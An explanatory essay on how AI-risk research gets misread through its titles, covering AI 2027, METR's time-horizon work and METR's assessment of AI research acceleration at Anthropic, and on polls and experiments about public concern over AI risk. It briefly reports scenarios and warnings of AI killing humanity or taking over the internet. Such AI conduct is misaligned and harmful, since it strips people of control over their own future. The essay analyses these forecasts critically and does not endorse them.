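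Han's survey figures suggest that commenters also differ from people who only read. Readers of technical forums, in turn, differ from the general public. In Waller and Anderson's data, half of Reddit's programming communities scored among the oldest fifth of all communities, and over a third scored among the most masculine fifth. These scores reflect which other communities a subreddit shares users with, rather than the age or sex of each member. Still, a programmers' forum is a poor guide to what nurses or pensioners think about AI, and programmers have more reason than most to worry about their jobs.

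### What newspaper readers wrote instead

Comments on a newspaper essay show how different another crowd can be. In 2026, the New York Times published a guest essay by Nate Soares, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Someone then had the AI model Claude Fable sort the readers' comments by theme, leaving out any with fewer than two upvotes. That left 199 comments with 4,372 upvotes between them. These are some of the themes:

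| Theme | Comments | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Greed will keep the AI race going, whatever the warnings | 8 | 547 |
| Soares is right, so slow or pause AI | 12 | 456 |
| Serious alarm about losing control of AI | 11 | 246 |
| AI isn't an agent and doesn't want anything | 16 | 200 |
| The alarm is marketing | 8 | 152 |

The last two are the standard ways of dismissing AI risk. Together they made up 12% of the comments and 8% of the upvotes. Adding the comments that called the threat overblown or called AI a financial bubble raises the figures only to about 16% and 9%. One person who saw the results was surprised, because they constantly saw these views on YouTube, Reddit and Hacker News.

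That person may have been right about those sites, or may have been remembering the comments that annoyed them, as dang describes. The count can't show which, because it includes no comments from Hacker News or Reddit. A fair comparison would use the same essay, categories and model for all three sites.

Even within this small sample, the ranking of themes depends on the measure. "AI isn't an agent" was the most common theme by number of comments but came ninth by upvotes. Comments about greed averaged 68 upvotes each, compared with about 13 for those that said AI isn't an agent. Times readers may have strongly preferred the view about greed. The gap may also reflect an advantage for comments posted early, since two or three of them would be enough to produce it in a group of only eight.

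The model also had to give each comment a single theme, so a reader who both feared extinction and blamed greedy companies would be counted under only one. Nobody reported checking its choices against a human's. Even a perfect count would describe only people who opened a newspaper's essay on AI risk and chose to comment, most of them probably left-leaning. The count is decent evidence that dismissing AI risk isn't the dominant response everywhere online, but very weak evidence of what share of the public dismisses it.

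## What is lost when AI research is discussed through its title?

An AI paper's title can leave out a condition, reduce a range of dates to a single year, make findings from a narrow sample sound general, or use a term without defining it. It can also keep circulating after the authors have changed their minds. Commenters sometimes supply the missing details, but they can also leave out more.

Four cases show this fairly clearly: the scenario "AI 2027", the news stories about its authors' later forecasts, a 2025 paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and a November 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. All four are about AI, unlike most of the experiments on headlines. But they are famous cases, chosen because people argued about them, so they can show how a title distorts research, not how often.

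### The year in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, is a detailed story about the near future by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and several co-authors. The story goes from the full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). In one of its two endings, AI kills everybody.

The obvious reading of the title is that the authors expected all this to happen in 2027. Their actual forecasts were later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which Lifland wrote for the group behind the scenario. When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. (A median here is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived.)

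The title *AI 2027* made more sense when the writing began. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's overall timeline was then similar to the median of its lead author, Kokotajlo. That median had been 2027 since December 2022. Kokotajlo moved it to 2028 in February 2025, so when the story was published two months later, its title was already a year earlier than his median.

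AI 2027 is set in what was then its authors' "modal" year for AGI, meaning the single most likely year. A mode and a median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 48% spread thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030. This forecaster could honestly write a story set in 2027 while thinking there was an 85% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive that year.

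Lifland's defence of writing AI 2027 as a specific story is reasonable. He told the AXRP podcast that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis in detail is valuable even if it is unlikely. A story needs dates, and a range such as 2026 to 2050 would make a poor title. But someone who sees only the title can't tell whether the story is a worked example or a prediction.

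Tenoke (2025) posted *AI 2027* on Hacker News, where the thread got 949 points and 621 comments. Many of the comments discussed it as a story. People called it science fiction, complained about its portrayal of China, praised the web design, or argued at length over whether its authors had the technical background to predict anything. One commenter admitted to not finishing it.

A few commenters had read further into the document and supplied what the title left out. When someone asked for a slower scenario to compare, the user ddp26 pointed out that the forecasts in the linked research pages were distributions, and that the research was consistent with a similar story taking eight to ten years instead of two. Elsewhere in the thread, ddp26 complained that many people were reacting only to the narrative. Another user cited footnote 36 in response to the charge of bias against China.

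Under a comment by mchusma, one user wrote that the story left out physical limits on manufacturing chips and training large models. The reply linked to the authors' separate forecast of computing power and named the relevant section. The forecast may be wrong, but the authors had addressed these limits.

Commenters also found problems that further reading would not resolve. One quoted the happier ending and pointed out that it avoids a coup by AI but leaves a handful of people able to carry out one themselves. Another thought there would be more political resistance than the scenario allows for. Both are good objections whether the scenario happens in 2027 or 2035.

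### The expert who "delayed" the end of humanity

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates. The Guardian covered it in January under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner ran the same headline without the word "Leading", but its article says that the new forecast "does not contain a guess for when AI may destroy humanity". Someone who read only the headline would think that there was a predicted date for human extinction and that an expert had just moved it back.

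According to the article, the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, as opposed to 2027, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Someone who compared 2034 with the year in the original title would see a delay of seven years. The authors' own medians for AGI had moved much less:

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
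| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |

(The changes follow the AI Futures Project in treating "2028" as the middle of 2028.)

Lifland lists several mistakes in the coverage. Some newspapers implied that he and his coauthors had once been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with the new model's output, although the two are different kinds of number. Several presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although they came from Lifland's settings. Lifland and his coauthors accept part of the blame because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They have since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

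The April title, "AI 2027", made the authors sound surer of an early date than they were, and the January title, with the words "delays timeline", made them sound as if they had abandoned that date. Someone who saw only the titles could easily conclude that a confident prediction had failed, although the authors had never made one.

The January headline then went out of date too. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo also checked the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been roughly 65% as fast as they predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

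On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The rest of the title announces that an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, now looks set for 2027 after all. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than work without AI, even if it could hire the best in the world. They put the chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author.

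The authors' views are now closer to their original title than they were when they published it. But the new title leaves out the forecast's assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the same post calls it incredibly urgent to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who reads only the title sees an unconditional prediction and misses that the post is closer to a warning about something its authors are trying to prevent.

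### Four hours of whose time?

Probably the most widely discussed graph in AI comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The paper rates tasks by how long they take human experts, then estimates the length of task an AI can complete half the time. Someone who saw only the title would naturally think it measured how long an AI can keep working.

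The researchers first timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks and recorded how often each model succeeded. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the time the task takes a person. In its simplest form the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "50% time horizon" is h, because the model has a 50% chance of success when t = h. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person one hour, and a 90% chance on one that takes about 27 minutes. The formula doesn't include the time the AI needs.

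In March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In its announcement of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR extended the trend and predicted that in under five years AI agents would complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. At that rate, going from 50 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes a little under eight doublings, or about four and a half years.

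The user spicypete (2025) submitted *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to Hacker News that December, after METR had tested a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. An early copy of the submission shows that in the first two hours its title also included "Opus 4.5 has 50% horizon of 4h49M". That part was later removed, which fits the site's preference for original titles. The original title was less informative because it left out both the result and the 50% condition.

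Neither version included the uncertainty. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The next month, one of the paper's main authors wrote in a list of common misreadings (METR, 2026) that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Several people in spicypete's thread thought the hours measured how long the AI worked. Two suggested that a company could cheat by making its model slower, but that wouldn't change the result, because METR timed the people. Another commenter correctly described the measure as "human-equivalent hours" and not the AI's running time, but then said that if the AI fails at a four-hour task, "you've potentially wasted the 4 hours", and asked what happens when it gets stuck in hour three. The misreading is so natural that even the person correcting it repeated it. Another user accidentally gave a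 better illustration by describing an AI that had spent 15 minutes on work that would have taken that person more than four hours.

The thread was better on reliability. One user noticed that although Opus 4.5 was well ahead at 50%, an older model, GPT-5.1, still led at 80%. This is a useful caveat, but GPT-5.1's lead may partly come from the way METR draws the curve. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks also affect the estimate for short ones. For example, a new model might do better on the longest tasks and get a flatter fitted curve, with h at five hours and b at 0.7. Its 80% horizon would be about 41 minutes, compared with an hour for the model in the earlier example, even if it were no worse at short tasks. METR's author warns about this effect.

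Another commenter sensibly asked for versions of the graph at 95% and 99% success rates, since few people would give an important job to a system that fails half the time. But METR's author explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks. The original paper had about 170 tasks in total.

### From software to everything

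The paper's original title also left out the kind of task. When the researchers presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, they called it *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Adding "Software" improved the title, but the Hacker News thread still had the old one because it linked to METR's original announcement.

The type of task matters a lot. METR reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see the screen poorly. If that ratio applied to a model with a software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, its horizon for visual computer use would be about three to seven minutes. The same model could then fairly be described by the headline "AI can now do five-hour tasks" or "AI can now do five-minute tasks".

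The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis saw this problem early. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they praise the technical paper for describing its limits carefully but say that METR's blog and tweets left those limits out. They quote a tweet that predicts AI would do a reasonable job within a year on most messy mental tasks of more than an hour, and the tweet doesn't mention software. Their complaint about the blog is partly right. The summary at the top of METR's announcement does say "software tasks" when it makes the five-year prediction, but it omits the 50% success rate.

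Their own title also omits the article's praise. It continues "and why it hardly makes sense", but the article calls some of the work terrific and the paper worth reading. A sceptic who shared only the title would pass on only the contempt.

Marcus and Davis object, more fundamentally, that the length of a task is a poor measure of its difficulty. People take longer to count the words in a longer passage, and one could choose a set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that gave a model a horizon of 30 seconds, or another set that gave it a horizon of 20 minutes. They conclude that nobody should use the graph to predict anything.

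Later work supports some of this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about two minutes and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. So raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

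But the trend has held up better than the individual figures. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. (One possible bias remains untested, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people.)

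This means the number in the early Hacker News title was among the least reliable parts of the research. The doubling time is a better summary, and METR's author names the long-run trend as one of the paper's most important results. Still, a reliable trend in software tasks doesn't show when AI will take over anything. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists use the chart to argue that AGI is near, people worried about safety use it to argue that catastrophe is near, and chief executives change strategy because of it. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is.

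These horizons are now out of date. METR later warned in its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too easy for newer models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities have become harder to measure.

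A headline can report more than one finding. The full title of Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026) reports both that AI is still improving on tasks with checkable answers and that it lags on judgment. It is a fair summary. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article itself is less careful. It says the original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper gave a doubling time of seven months and said only that progress might have sped up in 2024.

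### One company and a missing "if"

The title of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is hard to fault because it names the subject, the company and the month. But it doesn't give a result, so other people supplied one.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study by a small METR team, whose main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team examined internal performance data, staffing, computing power and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI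 itself.

Lorica's article gives all these limits, but his title refers to one company as "the teams building AI". The day after METR published its report, Ajeya Cotra, who works there but didn't work on the report, made a bolder claim in her title, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She uses "dramatically" in the sense defined by Anthropic's safety policy, which requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed that line. Someone who saw only the title would probably take "dramatically" for ordinary emphasis.

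Her subtitle has an important "if" in it. It says that superintelligence within a year follows from a "naive extrapolation", and only if the acceleration compounds. A Hacker News submission has a title and no subtitle, so the condition would vanish as soon as somebody posted the link there. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, fitted his condition into the title itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, needed just the word "potential". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making better AI.)

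It is easy to see how much these titles leave out by working through the numbers. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by 1.7 times. Raising the total speed-up to the power of AI's share gives about the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Other figures from the same debate give quite different results:

| Total speed-up | Share due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
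|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3.0 (top of the range METR would find unsurprising) | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1.3 (bottom of that range) | 80% | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (with other companies' models) | 80% | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 1.4 |

The last row comes from a challenge to the 80% figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers who work faster need more computing power to test their ideas, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy more. The post uses a simple model of software progress:

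progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI doubles the amount of research labour and computing power stays the same, progress increases by a factor of 1.46. If both double, progress doubles too. Tadepalli estimates that counting the extra computing power separately brings AI's share below 50%. The figure "80% due to AI" therefore depends on how one counts computing power that a company bought because of AI. Tadepalli's argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, so it doesn't refute METR's estimate.

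In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might speed up its own development, separated two conclusions that the titles combined. He thought the METR report was strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

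His reason is that an intelligence explosion needs every step of a loop to work. Better models have to provide more research labour, which has to increase the total research effort, which has to produce better models. The report made him much more confident about the first step. It also counted against the strictest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back progress, since progress had already doubled. But the shortage could still arrive later, and he called an explosion "far from inevitable". Two days earlier, the title of the AI Futures Project's update had said that one looked set to happen in 2027.

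Reading the METR report would help with most of this, but not everything. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR says that most of the evidence the team had found most informative was removed. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Even a careful reader therefore has to take a good deal on trust, and so does every commenter who argues about the number.

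Davidson and Tadepalli posted their corrections on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk in detail and vote on each other's posts. The corrections are better than most comments posted under a headline on the day it appears, but they took time to write. Davidson's came a week after the report and Tadepalli's came after 23 days. On a site that ranks stories the way Hacker News does, a thread from the first day would have dropped off the front page long before either correction could influence it.

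## What changes the public's beliefs about AI risk and timelines?

Headlines warning that AI could cause a catastrophe make people slightly more willing to believe it, at least just after reading them. An hour-long talk seems to shift newcomers' beliefs more, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Polls show that Americans became much more wary of AI around 2023, but their concern hasn't risen steadily since then as the technology has advanced. Unlike most research on headlines, this evidence is about AI itself, but almost none of it covers Reddit or Hacker News, and very little covers when people expect powerful AI to arrive.

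### Five headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on AI headlines with 10,800 people. The experiments tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

The researchers randomly assigned people to see five headlines about existential risk, five about present harms, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. Each headline came with a short lead text. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant. The rewriting makes the comparison cleaner, but it also makes the headlines tamer than many that people see in a feed.

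Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first experiment, in February 2024, asked 3,000 Americans about capability. The second, in May, asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact. The third, in June, asked 4,800 Americans about all three. These are the effects of the existential-risk headlines, compared with seeing no headlines:

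| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
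| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so they adjusted their p-values.

An effect of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not moving. That is modest but not trivial for five headlines. The effect on the ten-point scale was only about half as large relative to the scale's length, and could easily be due to chance.

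The headlines about existential risk didn't make people dismiss present harms. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive. The one negative estimate, for impact in May, just missed the threshold, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it.

### What the result settles

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had believed the distraction argument, admitted that he was wrong, having changed his mind more than a year earlier. He is quoted in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He distinguished between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that lobby for AI policy, and thought that neither had happened. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an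 open question. That seems right, because a survey of the public can't show how a ministry divides its budget.

A commenter under the LessWrong post pointed out that the reverse effect could still exist, with headlines about biased algorithms making people take extinction less seriously. Hoes and Gilardi's data could be used to test this, because one group saw only headlines about present harms, but their analysis focuses on the other direction.

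It is less clear that people are "more concerned" about present harms, as the paper's abstract claims. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* makes the same claim in its title. Participants rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, but about equal in impact. The LessWrong post points out that people can think a risk is less likely without being less concerned about it. For example, people insure against house fires even though most think a parking ticket is more likely.

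The equal impact ratings are themselves strange, perhaps because a ten-point scale is a bad way to compare a serious social problem with the end of humanity.

### What five headlines can't show

The clearest effect was on how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe, but this measure is hard to interpret. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that it might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. Someone could also become surer that AI can cause a catastrophe without thinking that it will. A graph in the paper shows how likely each group thought existential risks were, but the text doesn't give the headlines' effect on that rating.

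The likelihood question also combines risk with timing. Suppose one person is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2045 and another is sure that it never will. Both should give the lowest rating for the next ten years. If a headline convinces the first person that it will happen in 2030, their rating should rise sharply, even though they expect the same outcome as before. The experiments therefore can't separate a change in someone's AI timeline from a change in how dangerous they think AI is.

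Nobody followed up with the participants, so the effect could have lasted a month or only a few hours. The effect of repeated exposure over time is also untested. Five warnings in a row is more than most people see in one visit to a front page, but a regular reader may see hundreds in a year. The effects might add up, or readers might get used to the warnings, as Upworthy's readers perhaps did with its headlines.

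A smaller problem is that the control group saw no headlines, so some of the effect might come from simply reading about powerful AI rather than from what the headlines said about danger. A group that saw five neutral headlines about AI would have helped separate the two.

### An hour of argument

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a much fuller kind of exposure, a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, whose New York Times essay drew the comments described earlier, spent about 13 minutes summarising the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

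Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The abstract instead gives the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. Both figures are correct, but the median's increase is about three times as large because the median could only jump from one range to the next. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times.

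How much people moved depended on how familiar they already were with the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

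Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the people who knew a little. Nine of them moved up and none moved down. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine moving up would be 1/2⁹, or 1 in 512. So these people were very unlikely to be changing their answers at random, but the ratio doesn't explain why they moved up. Only two experts changed their answers. Both moved down, which would happen by chance one time in four. The experts had rated their own expertise, so they weren't necessarily AI researchers.

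There are several reasons to be careful with these results:

- **Self-selection.** People who go to an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* aren't typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.
- **No control group.** Nobody answered both surveys after sitting through a different talk, so the change could partly come from answering the same question twice or from thinking about AI for an hour.
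- **Social pressure.** The survey was anonymous, but attendees had just spent an hour listening to someone who obviously thinks that the right answer is high.
- **Missing answers.** Forty people took only the first survey. If some of them left because they found the talk unconvincing, the remaining 89 make it look more persuasive than it was.
- **The order of the questions.** The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who found the arguments new and striking might look back and decide that they had known only "a little", which would exaggerate the pattern in the table.

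Soares was also the speaker and an author of both the book and the study. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about this risk for years. His coauthor ran the conversation. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and their paper openly discusses self-selection and social pressure. But they are a good reason for someone with no stake in the answer to repeat the study, ideally by randomly choosing who attends from a waiting list.

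Attendees' average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who knew a little. Kestin and Soares interpret this as people really updating their beliefs. But attendees may equally have just felt that they knew more, as people seem to after sharing an article they haven't read. The survey had no factual questions, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

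As a proportion of the scale, the average shift at Harvard (6.4 points out of a possible 100) was about the same as the effect of the five headlines in February 2024 (0.28 out of a possible 4, or 7%). This doesn't mean that five headlines are as persuasive as an hour with Nate Soares, because the scales measure different things and 82% of the Harvard group already knew at least a moderate amount about the arguments. Newcomers, who moved about twice as far as the average attendee, are the better comparison.

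### Does concern follow the news?

Polls should show whether news about AI changes public opinion, and September 2026 was a good test. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. Days earlier, two former Anthropic safety researchers had said publicly that existential threats were getting too little attention.

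At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The warnings apparently had no effect on this figure, though they were about losing control of AI, not daily life.

The same September poll found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The release doesn't compare this figure with an earlier one, so it can't show whether the warnings raised concern.

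YouGov has asked a similar question several times, namely how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. YouGov (2023) started with a very large sample of 20,810 Americans. Combining its later polls with a late-2024 survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives this series:

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
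| Late 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

AI improved a lot over these two years, but concern about extinction fell and then recovered. The six-point rise in spring 2025 is barely larger than sampling error could explain, since YouGov (2025) reports a margin of error of about four points for the June poll alone.

In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI. It is slightly lower than the last AI figure, which may be chance. Because the wording changed, the new figure can't safely be added to the series.

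Concern about AI ending humanity has recently become divided by political ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives by September 2026. This suggests that frightening news alone isn't enough to change people's minds, since it should have made conservatives more concerned too.

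It may matter who gives the warning. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested a message telling people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. That fits the YouGov figures, but a consultancy's message test is weak evidence. Liberals may also have become more worried for other reasons, such as distrust of the government in charge of AI policy.

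### Three polls, three trends

General wariness of AI has a different history from fear of extinction. Pew Research Center (2026) reports the percentage of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time that ChatGPT made AI famous. Since then the figure has barely moved. (Pew carried out the latest survey in June 2026, so it can't show any effect of the September warnings.)

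Gallup (2026), by contrast, found that the proportion of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. A reader would conclude that alarm had surged if they saw only Gallup's last two figures, but that nothing had happened if they saw only Pew's.

Poll results differ partly because the questions are worded differently. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that many people choose a middle answer when a poll offers one. In 2026, 37% told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited, and 52% told Gallup that AI did equal harm and good. Roser also notes that Pew's 2021 question included a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The change in wording makes the comparison with 2021 less certain, so the flat stretch since 2023 is the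 more reliable part of the trend.

Changing a poll's answer options can also hide a trend. In YouGov's polls, the proportion expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and YouGov (2026) found 47% again in March 2026. But the middle option had changed from "neither positive nor negative", which 16% chose in June, to "equally positive and negative", which 27% chose in March. Some people who would have picked "negative" with the June options may have picked the new middle option in March, which could hide a further rise in negative expectations.

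YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser leaves such polls out because they can be badly biased. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. YouGov's polls are therefore better evidence of whether concern has risen than of how many people are concerned, though using them to track changes assumes the bias stays about the same over time.

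Most repeated polls also show only the overall result, not whose views changed. If a million people become frightened and another million calm down, the total stays the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) can track individual changes because 1,241 of the 1,320 people in its summer survey had also taken part in the previous one, in February and March. Both surveys came before the September warnings, so interviewing the same people again would show fairly well whose beliefs those warnings changed.

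Even a real rise in concern may have little practical effect, because it is easy to tell a pollster that you are "somewhat concerned" about human extinction and then not think about it again for a year. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They aren't neutral, since they work in communications and policy advocacy and favour a different message.

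### Hardly anyone asks the public for a date

Polls are much less useful on timelines. In a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society* (2025), about a third of respondents expected developments such as mass unemployment or uncontrollable superintelligent machines. Many thought human-level AI and uncontrollable superintelligence were more than 20 years away. A single survey can't show whether people's expected dates have changed.

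Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs* explains that long-running, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare. One of the few exceptions is a YouGov tracker of whether Americans think robots will *ever* surpass human intelligence. It doesn't measure when they expect this to happen, so it wouldn't change if every American moved their forecast from 2070 to 2035.

Questions about the speed of AI development don't measure when people expect AGI. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both think so, since "too fast" is mostly a judgement about whether society is ready.

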